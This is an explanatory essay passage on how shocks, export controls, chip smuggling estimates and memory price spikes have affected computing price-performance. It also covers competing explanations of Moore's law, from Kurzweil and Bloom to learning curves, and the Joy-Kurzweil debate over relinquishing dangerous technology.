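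The extent of the agreement's role in this is disputed. Demand for personal computers was also recovering, companies had invested little during the slump, and the switch to a new generation of memory chips was difficult. In *Mismanaged Trade?* (1996), Kenneth Flamm argues that the Japanese ministry's guidance helped producers hold back output together, which made the shortage worse and earned them large extra profits. The American policy had been meant to protect American chipmakers, but most of them had already left the memory chip business.

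The increase affected buyers everywhere because those in other countries had few alternative suppliers. The European Community complained to GATT, the world trade body of the time, which ruled in 1988 against Japan's monitoring of prices in third countries.

The effect on whole computers was much smaller. If memory makes up a share s of a machine's cost and its price rises by a factor k, the cost of the machine rises by a factor of

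1 + s × (k − 1)

When memory is 10 percent of a computer's cost, doubling the price of memory makes the computer 10 percent more expensive. That offsets about three months of progress at a two-year doubling time. The high prices encouraged Samsung and others to build more factories. By 1990 the retail price of a megabyte of memory had fallen to about $100, well below its price before the shortage.

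### The shortage of 2020–22

The pandemic chip shortage had several causes. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in early 2020 and then found they needed the chips, while people working from home bought more computers. Factories were already running close to full capacity. The US Commerce Department found in a survey that the typical chip buyer's stock fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

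The worst shortages were of older and simpler chips, the kind that control a car's windows or brakes. These had little to do with the frontier of computing, but graphics cards were also scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine cryptocurrency. Nvidia's RTX 3080 came out in 2020 at a list price of $699. In theory, it could do nearly three times as many calculations per second as the previous card at that price. In the spring of 2021, it resold for as much as three times its list price.

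At those resale prices, the gain in price-performance over the previous generation almost disappeared. A chart using list prices would show price-performance nearly tripling in the same months. Kurzweil and Jurvetson mostly plot new machines at their launch prices, so this kind of shortage can hurt buyers without affecting the curve.

Engineers kept improving the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production with a new generation of smaller transistors in 2020, and Nvidia started shipping a much faster data-center chip, the H100, in 2022. By the middle of that year, graphics card prices had fallen back to about list price, so some buyers got less computing power for their money for a year or so.

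### American chip controls on China

The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. It had already limited sales to some companies, including the Chinese electronics firm Huawei. The government tightened the rules in October 2023, and in April 2025 it began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with those rules. It lifted the H20 restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

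The US government has since formally loosened the rules. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for China. Since January 2026 the government has considered licenses case by case for chips below certain limits on speed and memory. But the trade site Forkast says the conditions, including shipment caps, have made the market unworkable for Nvidia's best products.

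Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its products are a useful guide to what Chinese buyers can get without imports. The research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's 2026 output with Nvidia's. The table gives total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same number of calculations.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion calculations per second per dollar | 0.10 | 0.34 |
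| Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB per second) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power of those chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

A dollar therefore buys about 3.4 times as much calculation from Nvidia as from Huawei, which is roughly three and a half years of progress if calculation per dollar doubles every two years. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI had to assume a price of about $20,000 for the Huawei chip. Per dollar, the two chips can move about the same amount of data in and out of memory, which matters more for some AI tasks. But Nvidia's better software probably widens the gap in practice.

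The gap in quantity is much larger. Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI traces this to the controls. Huawei's manufacturing partner can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, so it fits only half as many transistors into a given area. Huawei also can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. If it had to rely only on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

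Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia in 2026 without any controls, so the comparison overstates the controls' effect on Huawei. They had a more important effect on Chinese customers, who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. China accounted for roughly a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-center sales before the controls. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there, compared with 72 percent in the United States. American companies have also spent far more on data centers than Chinese ones, so the controls don't explain the whole difference.

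Estimates of China's AI computing power depend on what they include. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their share was falling. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes them, along with computers that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), compared with about 20 million worldwide.

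### How much gets through?

Smuggling is hard to measure, so estimates have wide ranges. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate how many banned AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts with indictments and news investigations of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each is likely to sell. The two totals should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and enter the Chinese market. They came to about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The combined estimate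 is 660,000, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent is detected, a range so wide that the rate is close to a guess. Trade records give some independent evidence of smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

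Nvidia long denied that its advanced chips were reaching China in this way. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this Huang's first public acknowledgment.

Much of the hearing was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them at its sites. Huang testified that he had learned of a government investigation into the company in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang (2026) said in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them, and that "no company alone can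 stop smuggling."

Chinese developers can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting remote access to data centers abroad. The current export controls generally allow this. The Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained about such access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

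The policy also raises prices for Chinese buyers who turn to smugglers. Epoch AI lists one dealer who sold chips worth $180 million at the manufacturer's price for $230 million, a markup of about 28 percent, and another who sold about $50 million worth for $103 million, a markup of about 106 percent. Even at double the normal price, a current Nvidia chip would deliver 0.17 trillion calculations per second per dollar, well above the 0.10 for Huawei's. Buyers with a reliable smuggler therefore lose a year or two of progress, compared with more than three years for those who have to buy from Huawei.

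So the controls have clearly lowered China's curve, by an amount that varies from buyer to buyer, but they haven't slowed growth worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Nvidia has generally sold everything it can make, so the chips that Chinese customers couldn't buy presumably went to customers elsewhere.

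### The memory squeeze of 2025–26

The most recent shock came from excess demand. AI data centers use enormous amounts of memory, and memory makers can't add factories quickly. According to the research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year before, while shipments had grown by only about 4 percent. That means the average price was about 4.5 times as high. A shift toward more expensive kinds of memory may explain some of the increase, but most of it must come from higher prices for the same kinds.

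Memory prices were still rising in the fourth quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) gives a forecast of another 10 to 15 percent increase for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. These increases are smaller than before, but *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that industry sources expect the leading manufacturers' supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent over the next two or three quarters.

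In 1988 memory was a modest part of the cost of a computer, but it is now a very large part of the cost of an AI data center. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, when their total capital spending will be 50 percent higher. On those figures, their spending on memory would more than double in 2027, while their spending on everything else, including processors and buildings, would fall by about 9 percent.

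The effect on an ordinary computer is smaller but still noticeable. If memory made up 15 percent of a machine's cost in 2025 and then became 4.5 times as expensive, the machine would cost about one and a half times as much, according to the formula from the 1986 case. A manufacturer would need more than a year of normal progress in the other parts to offset that increase.

Accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations for AI, also became more expensive to rent. Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call, reports that finance chief Colette Kress said customers were renewing long leases on older chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. The typical increase may have been smaller. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an hourly price of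 $2.74 from actual transactions in mid-October and $3.53 from advertised rates. Renters had been paying around $2 an hour in late 2025.

Rental prices may already be starting to fall. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers.

Whether price-performance fell in 2026 depends on the product. A dollar bought far less memory than a year earlier, and in October it bought perhaps a quarter less rental time on an H100. For new accelerators, price-performance most likely kept rising, but more slowly. Nvidia's new chips do much more work than the ones they replace, but Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that rising costs have led the company to revise its prices for the next fiscal year. The price of using AI models continued to fall because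 each chip was producing more output. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold.

On a chart of memory prices alone, a 4.5-fold increase would disrupt the trend more than the five-year worldwide halt imagined earlier. But Kurzweil's chart plots whole machines, and the added cost of a typical computer would lower that computer's point by less than a fifth of an order of magnitude.

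### Local and global, temporary and lasting

| Case | Effect | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell's patents, 1956 | Probably a small gain | World | Lasting |
| Orders for early chips, 1962–68 | Cheap chips at least one to two years sooner | World | Probably lasting |
| Soviet planning, copying and CoCom | Main computer family about seven years behind | Soviet bloc | Decades |
| US–Japan agreement, 1986 | Memory at perhaps twice its trend price | World, one component | Two to three years |
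| Chip shortage, 2020–22 | Some graphics cards at up to three times list price | World, some products | One to two years |
| Controls on China, from 2022 | Domestic chips give about 3.4 times less calculation per dollar | China | Continuing |
| Memory squeeze, 2025–26 | Memory about 4.5 times as expensive in a year | World, mainly one component | Continuing |

The effect of the early chip orders on cost counts as "probably lasting", assuming engineers kept building on what they had learned from cheap chips. If private demand would have caught up by 1970 anyway, the gain was temporary.

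The two memory shocks affected the whole world because a few companies make nearly all DRAM and raised prices together. Soviet planners and American export officials did not have such a wide effect because other customers and suppliers could carry on without the country concerned.

How long the damage lasts seems to depend on whether high prices can bring in new supply. They did after 1988, when Samsung expanded, and they probably will again once memory makers finish new factories, though that takes years. High prices for computing in China also attract smugglers and investment in Huawei, but they can't bring in lithography machines that foreign companies aren't allowed to sell. The Soviet gap lasted for a similar reason, since factories that had no competitors and couldn't buy foreign tools had little way to respond to a shortage.

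No case in the table permanently set back the world frontier, but none was intended to. The United States wanted to keep its lead over the Soviet Union and China, and it continued to fund faster computers at home.

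## What has kept computing improving, and how fast does it improve now?

The American controls reduced China's access to computing without slowing the world frontier, because companies elsewhere kept buying and designing chips. A worldwide fall in money or effort might slow it, depending on what makes computing improve. Kurzweil credits a feedback loop in which better computers help engineers build better ones. Other writers credit growing research budgets, targets that the whole industry expects to meet, or the experience companies gain by making more chips. These explanations could all be partly right, but they imply different effects from a cut in money or effort.

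### Kurzweil's feedback loop

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil starts with V, the amount of computing a fixed sum buys, and W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

He considers this a cautious assumption, because separate improvements multiply each other. If a better circuit and a better algorithm each double V, together they quadruple it. He also assumes that people learn faster when they have better computers:

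dW/dt = c₂V

Combining the two gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows exponentially with a constant doubling time.

In Kurzweil's data the doubling time gets shorter, so he adds N, the resources people devote to computing:

dW/dt = c₂NV

He assumes that N also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), because the economy and the computer industry are expanding. The solution is then

W = W₀ × exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

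with one exponential inside another, which is the double exponential growth he sees in his data.

As the Depression example showed, the growth rate in this model is proportional to N, so a permanent cut in N would permanently slow growth. Kurzweil doesn't stress this. If price-performance doubled every year and N then fell by half and stayed there, each doubling would take two years, and ten years would bring a 32-fold gain instead of 1,024-fold. If N fell to zero, computers would stop improving but wouldn't get worse.

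The historical record suggests that computing's growth rate is less closely tied to spending than Kurzweil's equations imply. In his fitted formula the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the twentieth century, so by his equations N, the resources devoted to computing, should also have risen 3.4-fold, or about 1.2 percent a year. But in his appendix he puts those resources at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005. By Nordhaus's estimates, manufacturers made around 12,000 calculating machines a year in the first decade of the century. At $359 each, the price of a Burroughs, they would have cost about $4 million a year, or roughly $100 million in 2005 money. Even if spending on tabulators and other equipment was several times as high, resources grew by a factor of thousands.

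One possible reason is that extra money brings sharply diminishing returns, since ten laboratories working on the same problem don't solve it ten times as fast. A funding cut would then do much less harm than the model implies. If a 10,000-fold increase in resources raised the growth rate only 3.4-fold, halving resources would lengthen the doubling time by only about 10 percent. Another possibility is that improvements have become harder to find, so the industry needs more and more money to keep up its pace. In that case, a cut would do a lot of harm.

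### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence that improvements have become harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They estimated the number of researchers working on chips by dividing companies' research spending by the pay of skilled workers. By the mid-2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

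That works out to about 14 percent more researchers for each doubling. If the industry had stopped adding researchers, each doubling would have taken about 14 percent longer than the one before. By the mid-2010s, a doubling would have taken about 36 years with only as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

If research effort were permanently halved, growth would also halve at first. It would then slowly recover, because an industry that has made less progress still has some of the easier improvements left to make. Research effort doubled about every ten years over this period, so at that pace it would take about ten years to regain its old level. Chips would eventually improve at the old rate again, but would remain about ten years behind where they would otherwise have been.

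These calculations assume that progress is proportional to the number of researchers at any given time, which is probably too simple. Still, the estimate shows how progress can follow a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart while the research effort behind it grows enormously.

Hard disks offer more direct evidence that money affects the pace. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reports in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (The Technium, 2009) that IBM increased the density of its disks by about 25 percent a year from 1956 to 1991, a rate that let it earn comfortable profits from its patents. In the 1980s competitors began selling smaller disks that were improving much faster. IBM responded in 1990 with a target of 60 percent a year, everyone spent more on research, and by the late 1990s density was growing by more than 100 percent a year. Mark Kryder, chief technical officer of the disk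 maker Seagate, guessed that the industry could double the growth rate for less than double the research money.

Computers have also taken over part of the design work, as Kurzweil's feedback loop requires. From the 1980s, engineers could specify what a chip should do and let design software work out more of the detail. Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) estimates that without this software, chips would have stopped at around 150,000 transistors in the early 1980s, because no company could have coordinated enough engineers to design anything bigger. But the industry still needed many more researchers, so the feedback was too weak to sustain the pace by itself.

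AI could help keep computing improving. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange the components on several generations of its own AI processors, though some chip designers dispute that it does better than existing tools. In 2025 the company said that another system, AlphaEvolve, had found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming processor. Google didn't estimate how much more computing a dollar buys because of either system. If AI replaces many chip researchers, progress would depend less on the number of researchers and more on the amount of computing available.

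### Do companies meet the target because they expect to?

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that steady technological trends are partly self-fulfilling prophecies. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, supercomputer designers broadly agreed on how fast their machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. They used that rate to decide how fast their next machine had to be.

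One designer told MacKenzie that he had decided the ETA 10, a 1980s supercomputer, must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that new chips would probably be about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work at once.

Expectations also held designers back. A more ambitious machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and few customers would pay more than $20 million. MacKenzie therefore thinks the expected rate of improvement showed designers what was realistic, as well as pushing them to do better.

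The founders of Moore's law said similar things about chips. Carver Mead, the engineer who gave the law its name, said "it's about human belief", and in 1996 Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". By then the Semiconductor Industry Association was publishing roadmaps that listed the improvements the industry would need and when it would need them. A company supplying chemicals to chipmakers could look up how good its materials would have to be in a few years.

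Kelly replies that the exponential growth began before anyone knew about it. Disk density began growing exponentially in 1956, nine years before Moore's article, and Kurzweil's curve starts in 1900, when nobody could have been trying to follow it. But Kelly relies most on the part of Kurzweil's curve with the weakest data, and Nordhaus found almost no improvement before 1945. The next two decades are better evidence for Kelly, since Nordhaus found that costs fell by more than 40 percent a year between 1945 and 1965, before Moore's article appeared.

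Solar panels and batteries have become roughly 90 percent cheaper since 2009, which weakens Kelly's other argument. He wrote that year that neither was improving exponentially, even though investors wanted them to, so belief can't be enough. The price drop doesn't prove that belief drives progress, but solar panels and batteries are no longer counterexamples.

In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) describes how Moore predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, then changed this to every two years in 1975. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he left out those that fell well short of what was technically possible. Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reproduced the chart in popular articles in 1977 without making clear that chips had been left out, so readers saw nearly twenty years of unbroken growth.

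Mollick thinks foreign competition later kept companies on pace. In the late 1970s the Japanese government put about $250 million into a joint research program with the country's five main electronics companies. Most American firms had trouble with the next generation of memory chips, which stored 64 kilobits, and Japanese firms released theirs almost two years before them. Mollick thinks the whole generation would have been late without the Japanese firms. The cost of a memory chip fell quickly as production rose, so a company that entered the market late had higher costs than its rivals but had to match their low prices.

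If expectations drive progress, announcing a slower target could slow the industry, as long as everyone believed it. Kelly doubts this would last, because a single company that pressed ahead would restart the competition. Japanese companies did press ahead with the 64-kilobit chip, which supports his view, but they had government help. It isn't clear who would have pressed ahead if every major government had agreed on a slower pace.

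MacKenzie accepts that the physical world limits which trends can last, and he doesn't claim that people can make any prediction come true by believing it. Paul Ceruzzi (2005), in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism*, gives more weight than MacKenzie does to the technology's own logic. The historian Thomas Misa (2019) takes a position between the two. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares Moore's law to the laws of economics, which depend partly on how hard things are to make and partly on what people want and what powerful institutions announce.

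### Learning from production

Wally Rhines, who ran the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, prefers a simpler explanation, the learning curve. Unit costs tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time a manufacturer's total past output doubles. Bits&Chips reports that Rhines considers this close to a law of nature and thinks Moore's law follows from it. The learning curve also applies to solar cells and batteries.

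The price of early integrated circuits fell by about 23 percent with each doubling of total output. If total output doubles every year, the price falls by about 23 percent a year and follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The line would look the same if the price fell with time, regardless of output.

The two explanations lead to different predictions when production stops growing. Suppose total output has been doubling every year and annual production then stays at its current level. The next doubling takes two years, the one after that four, and the one after that eight. After ten years the price has only halved, whereas at its earlier rate of decline it would have fallen almost 14-fold.

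Rhines treats the fall in cost as inevitable, but on his own theory it continues at the same pace only if production keeps growing exponentially. The theory implies that the fall would slow sharply if demand stopped growing, even without a ban or a cut in research. The real slowdown would probably be milder, since American data from the Second World War suggest that experience accounts for only about half of such falls in cost.

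AI chips fit the learning curve well. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, and their performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. If the total sold to date grows at about the same rate as quarterly sales, the cost of computing falls by about 26 percent with each doubling of that total, close to the 23 percent for 1960s circuits. The match may be a coincidence, because the recent figures cover only a few years and measure computing power, while the older ones count chips.

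### Does exponential growth run by itself?

These explanations all make progress depend on something outside the technology, such as money, customers or competitors. Tuomi argues that anyone who claims exponential growth is implicitly denying this. In a bank account with a fixed interest rate, the future balance depends only on the present balance. If computing grew exponentially, its progress would likewise depend only on how good computers already were. Tuomi thinks such growth is rare in the real world and "usually ends when it starts to matter."

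In his account, though, the chip industry ran short of customers several times, and each time a new product created demand. Digital clocks and calculators came first, followed by minicomputers and mainframes. The IBM PC rescued the industry in the mid-1980s, when hardly any chipmakers could make a profit, and the World Wide Web did the same a decade later.

Tuomi also denies that prices fell at a steady exponential rate. He cites a price index for memory chips that fell by about 41 percent a year in the late 1970s but only about 19 percent a year between 1986 and 1996. The index for microprocessors fell by 12 percent in 1988 and by 66 percent in 1995.

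Kurzweil answered that external factors are "very much involved". Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, suggests that the two men were partly arguing about different things, because Tuomi used "exponential growth" in its strict mathematical sense and Kurzweil used it loosely.

Tuomi's inference is too strong even for strict exponential growth. Bloom and colleagues describe a case in which growth stayed roughly constant because companies kept increasing their research effort as the work became harder. Their case also shows that a smooth curve isn't proof that outside events don't matter, since the curve could be smooth because outside support kept arriving.

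Kurzweil's answer is more consistent with his equations than with what he told Spicer in 2009. He could reconcile the two by saying that no war or slump ever reduced outside resources enough to matter, but that wouldn't explain what would happen if the money stopped.

### How fast is computing improving now?

Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) extends Nordhaus's work to 2022. For ordinary processors (CPUs), it combines scores on standard test programs with retail prices. For graphics processors (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and have become the main hardware for AI, it uses a dataset from Epoch AI. The paper gives the rates in base-10 logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.

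| Period | CPUs: fall in cost per year | CPUs: time for cost to halve | GPUs: fall in cost per year | GPUs: time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.5 years | no data | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 3.4 years | 28% (from 2006) | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | about 21 years | 17% | 3.7 years |

The 3 percent annual fall in cost for recent CPUs is an average of four tests, and one of them lowers it considerably. That test measures how quickly a computer finishes a single job of floating-point arithmetic, and its estimated cost rose after 2015. Without it, CPU costs fell by about 9 percent a year. The overall rate also depends on how much work has moved to GPUs. Combining the two kinds of chip under different assumptions gives a fall of 4 to 17 percent a year since 2015. The later journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), dates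 the slowdown from 2010.

Until about 2004, computing improved partly because engineers could shrink transistors and pack more of them into the same area without using more power. When shrinking transistors no longer kept power use down, chips began to overheat at higher speeds, so manufacturers added more processors to each chip instead of making each processor much faster. Extra processors help only with work that a program can divide among them.

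Memory and hard disks have also been improving more slowly. According to Rieber, memory chip capacity used to quadruple every three years, but it only doubled between 2006 and 2010. Hard disks had been getting exponentially cheaper for about thirty years when floods in Thailand wrecked several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a while and then stayed fairly flat. *Trends in Computing* (Blok, 2011), which records Canadian shop prices and was updated until January 2021, shows no return to the old trend. The floods can't explain a whole decade, since the companies rebuilt their factories much sooner. The industry also shrank to three manufacturers around the same time, and disks were becoming harder to improve.

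AI chips are improving much faster than CPUs. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Between 2023 and 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year (90 percent range 36 to 66 percent), doubling every 1.7 years. The measure adjusts for arithmetic precision, so doing more calculations by using less precise numbers doesn't count as an improvement.

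The growth came in bursts. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 but does about 200 times as much work. This is a 37-fold gain per dollar in nine years, or again a doubling about every 1.7 years.

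Epoch AI's dashboard still showed 49 percent in November 2026, but its sales data end in 2025, before most of the recent rise in memory prices. The figures also use each chip's theoretical maximum speed, although AI chips are often idle while they wait for data, and they use the price of the chip alone, not of a whole server. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index, published in November 2026, that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

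Spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold over the same three years, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. On a literal reading of Kurzweil's equations, this should have made progress much faster, but the doubling time was about the same as the average since 2016. The effect may still come, since companies take years to design a chip and Nvidia began work on Blackwell before most of this spending occurred.

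### Is the curve still bending upward?

Some people still defend Kurzweil's double exponential against figures like these by arguing that GPUs are just the latest in his series of S-curves. If so, a trend fitted to a few years of GPU prices would miss the next type of hardware, just as a trend fitted to the last vacuum tubes would have missed the transistor. Forecasters who assumed a constant doubling time would have been too pessimistic for much of the last century.

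This can't be ruled out, but computing has already fallen behind Kurzweil's curve. In his 2005 appendix, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. A mainstream AMD graphics card of that year did about 21 trillion calculations per second for $270, or 8 × 10^13 per second for $1,000. That is about 1/125 of what he expected, or about 1/75 after allowing for inflation since 2000. His formula predicted that level of performance for 2016.

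Specialized chips don't close the gap. Google's most cost-effective AI chip of 2024 did about 4.5 × 10^14 low-precision operations per second per $1,000, based on Epoch AI's estimate of what the chip cost Google. The formula gives a figure about 50 times as high for that year. Kurzweil himself now describes the line as roughly straight.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will grow about 59-fold between 2026 and 2036. Kurzweil's formula gives about 4,500-fold.

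The price of using AI is falling much faster than the cost of hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, falls by a factor of five to ten each year for frontier models. Chips do 1.5 times as much per dollar each year, which can explain only a small part of that fall. Most of it must come from better models, more efficient software and competition between AI companies.

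Total AI computing power is also growing faster than chips are improving, because companies keep spending more. Sales of computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar about 1.5-fold, so spending is growing about 1.7-fold. If spending had stayed level, sales of computing power would have grown by about 50 percent a year instead of 150 percent.

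## How was the claim used to argue that restraint is futile?

The best-known dispute about restraining powerful technologies began when *Wired* published Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* in April 2000. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had helped design three families of microprocessors. He writes that his unease began in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil argue that people would become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil also gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

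Joy and Kurzweil both expected computing to keep growing exponentially. They disagreed about what people should do about it.

### What did Joy want to give up?

Joy was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules). An engineered virus or a tiny robot might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy feared that the newer technologies would need only knowledge, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups.

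His remedy is relinquishment, which he describes as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He doesn't list the research that should stop or ask chipmakers to slow down. He thinks people would first have to agree on what they wanted, and could then work out what to give up. He does say he would have to stop his own software work if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous.

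Joy accepted much of Kurzweil's forecast for hardware. Until 1999 he had expected Moore's law to end around 2010. Then progress in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit parts, persuaded him that the pace could last another thirty years. He wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought that would be enough power for the intelligent robots that Kurzweil and Moravec predicted.

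A millionfold gain in thirty years means one doubling every eighteen months. Kurzweil's formula gives about a billionfold gain over the same period, so Joy accepted exponential growth but not the ever-shorter doubling times. Joy's figure has held up better so far. From the formula's value for 2000 to the AMD graphics card of 2023, computing per dollar also doubled about every eighteen months, although molecular electronics hasn't replaced the ordinary transistor.

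Joy's main precedent for relinquishment is the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons. International bans on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. In Joy's account, the Americans realized that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so a country that develops them may end up arming its enemies. He also describes failed attempts at restraint. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology, was never adopted, and the US Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests when he wrote.

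Joy admits that his proposal would be harder to enforce than nuclear arms control. Nuclear tests release radioactivity that other countries can measure, and in 1945 governments could separate military from civilian work fairly well. But companies were developing the new technologies for ordinary customers, so inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise some privacy and trade secrets. Joy suggests new protection for intellectual property, and says scientists should adopt an ethical code like the Hippocratic oath and be willing to expose violations.

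This is probably the weakest part of his case. The 1972 convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons program after joining it.

### Kurzweil's reasons for rejecting a broad ban

Kurzweil replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (2000) and reused much of the text for years. He agrees with Joy that the dangers are real, and says he often defends Joy against people who think such technologies are impossible or very far off.

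The exponential record is central to that defense. In a letter printed in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange in *Technology Review*, Kurzweil argues that people underestimate future technology because they assume progress will continue at today's rate. Here the record supports Joy's alarm, since faster progress brings the dangers closer.

Kurzweil's case against relinquishment has several separate premises, and they depend on the record to different degrees.

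**There is no single thing to ban.** Kurzweil describes nanotechnology as the inevitable result of a trend toward smaller parts in all technology, which "myriad projects with diverse goals" are carrying forward. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), he told a committee of the US House of Representatives that parts were shrinking 5.6-fold in each dimension every decade, so most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s.

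The word "inevitable" is based directly on a trend, though in size rather than calculations per dollar. The claim that there are many separate projects does not depend on a trend, because anyone could check it by counting laboratories and companies. The claim is also much less true of computing hardware, which depends on a few makers of memory chips and lithography machines.

Kurzweil argues that giving up technology would be economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations. Exponential growth does make standing still more damaging. If technology doubles in price-performance every year, as he told the House committee, a country that stands still for five years ends up 32 times behind, compared with only 10 percent behind if technology improves by 2 percent a year. But the argument also depends on rivals carrying on, and a chart of past growth can't show whether they would do so under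 an agreement to stop.

Kurzweil told the House committee in 2003 that only a totalitarian state could enforce a halt, and that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology. He applied the argument to all three of Joy's fields in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004). It does not appear in *Promise and Peril*.

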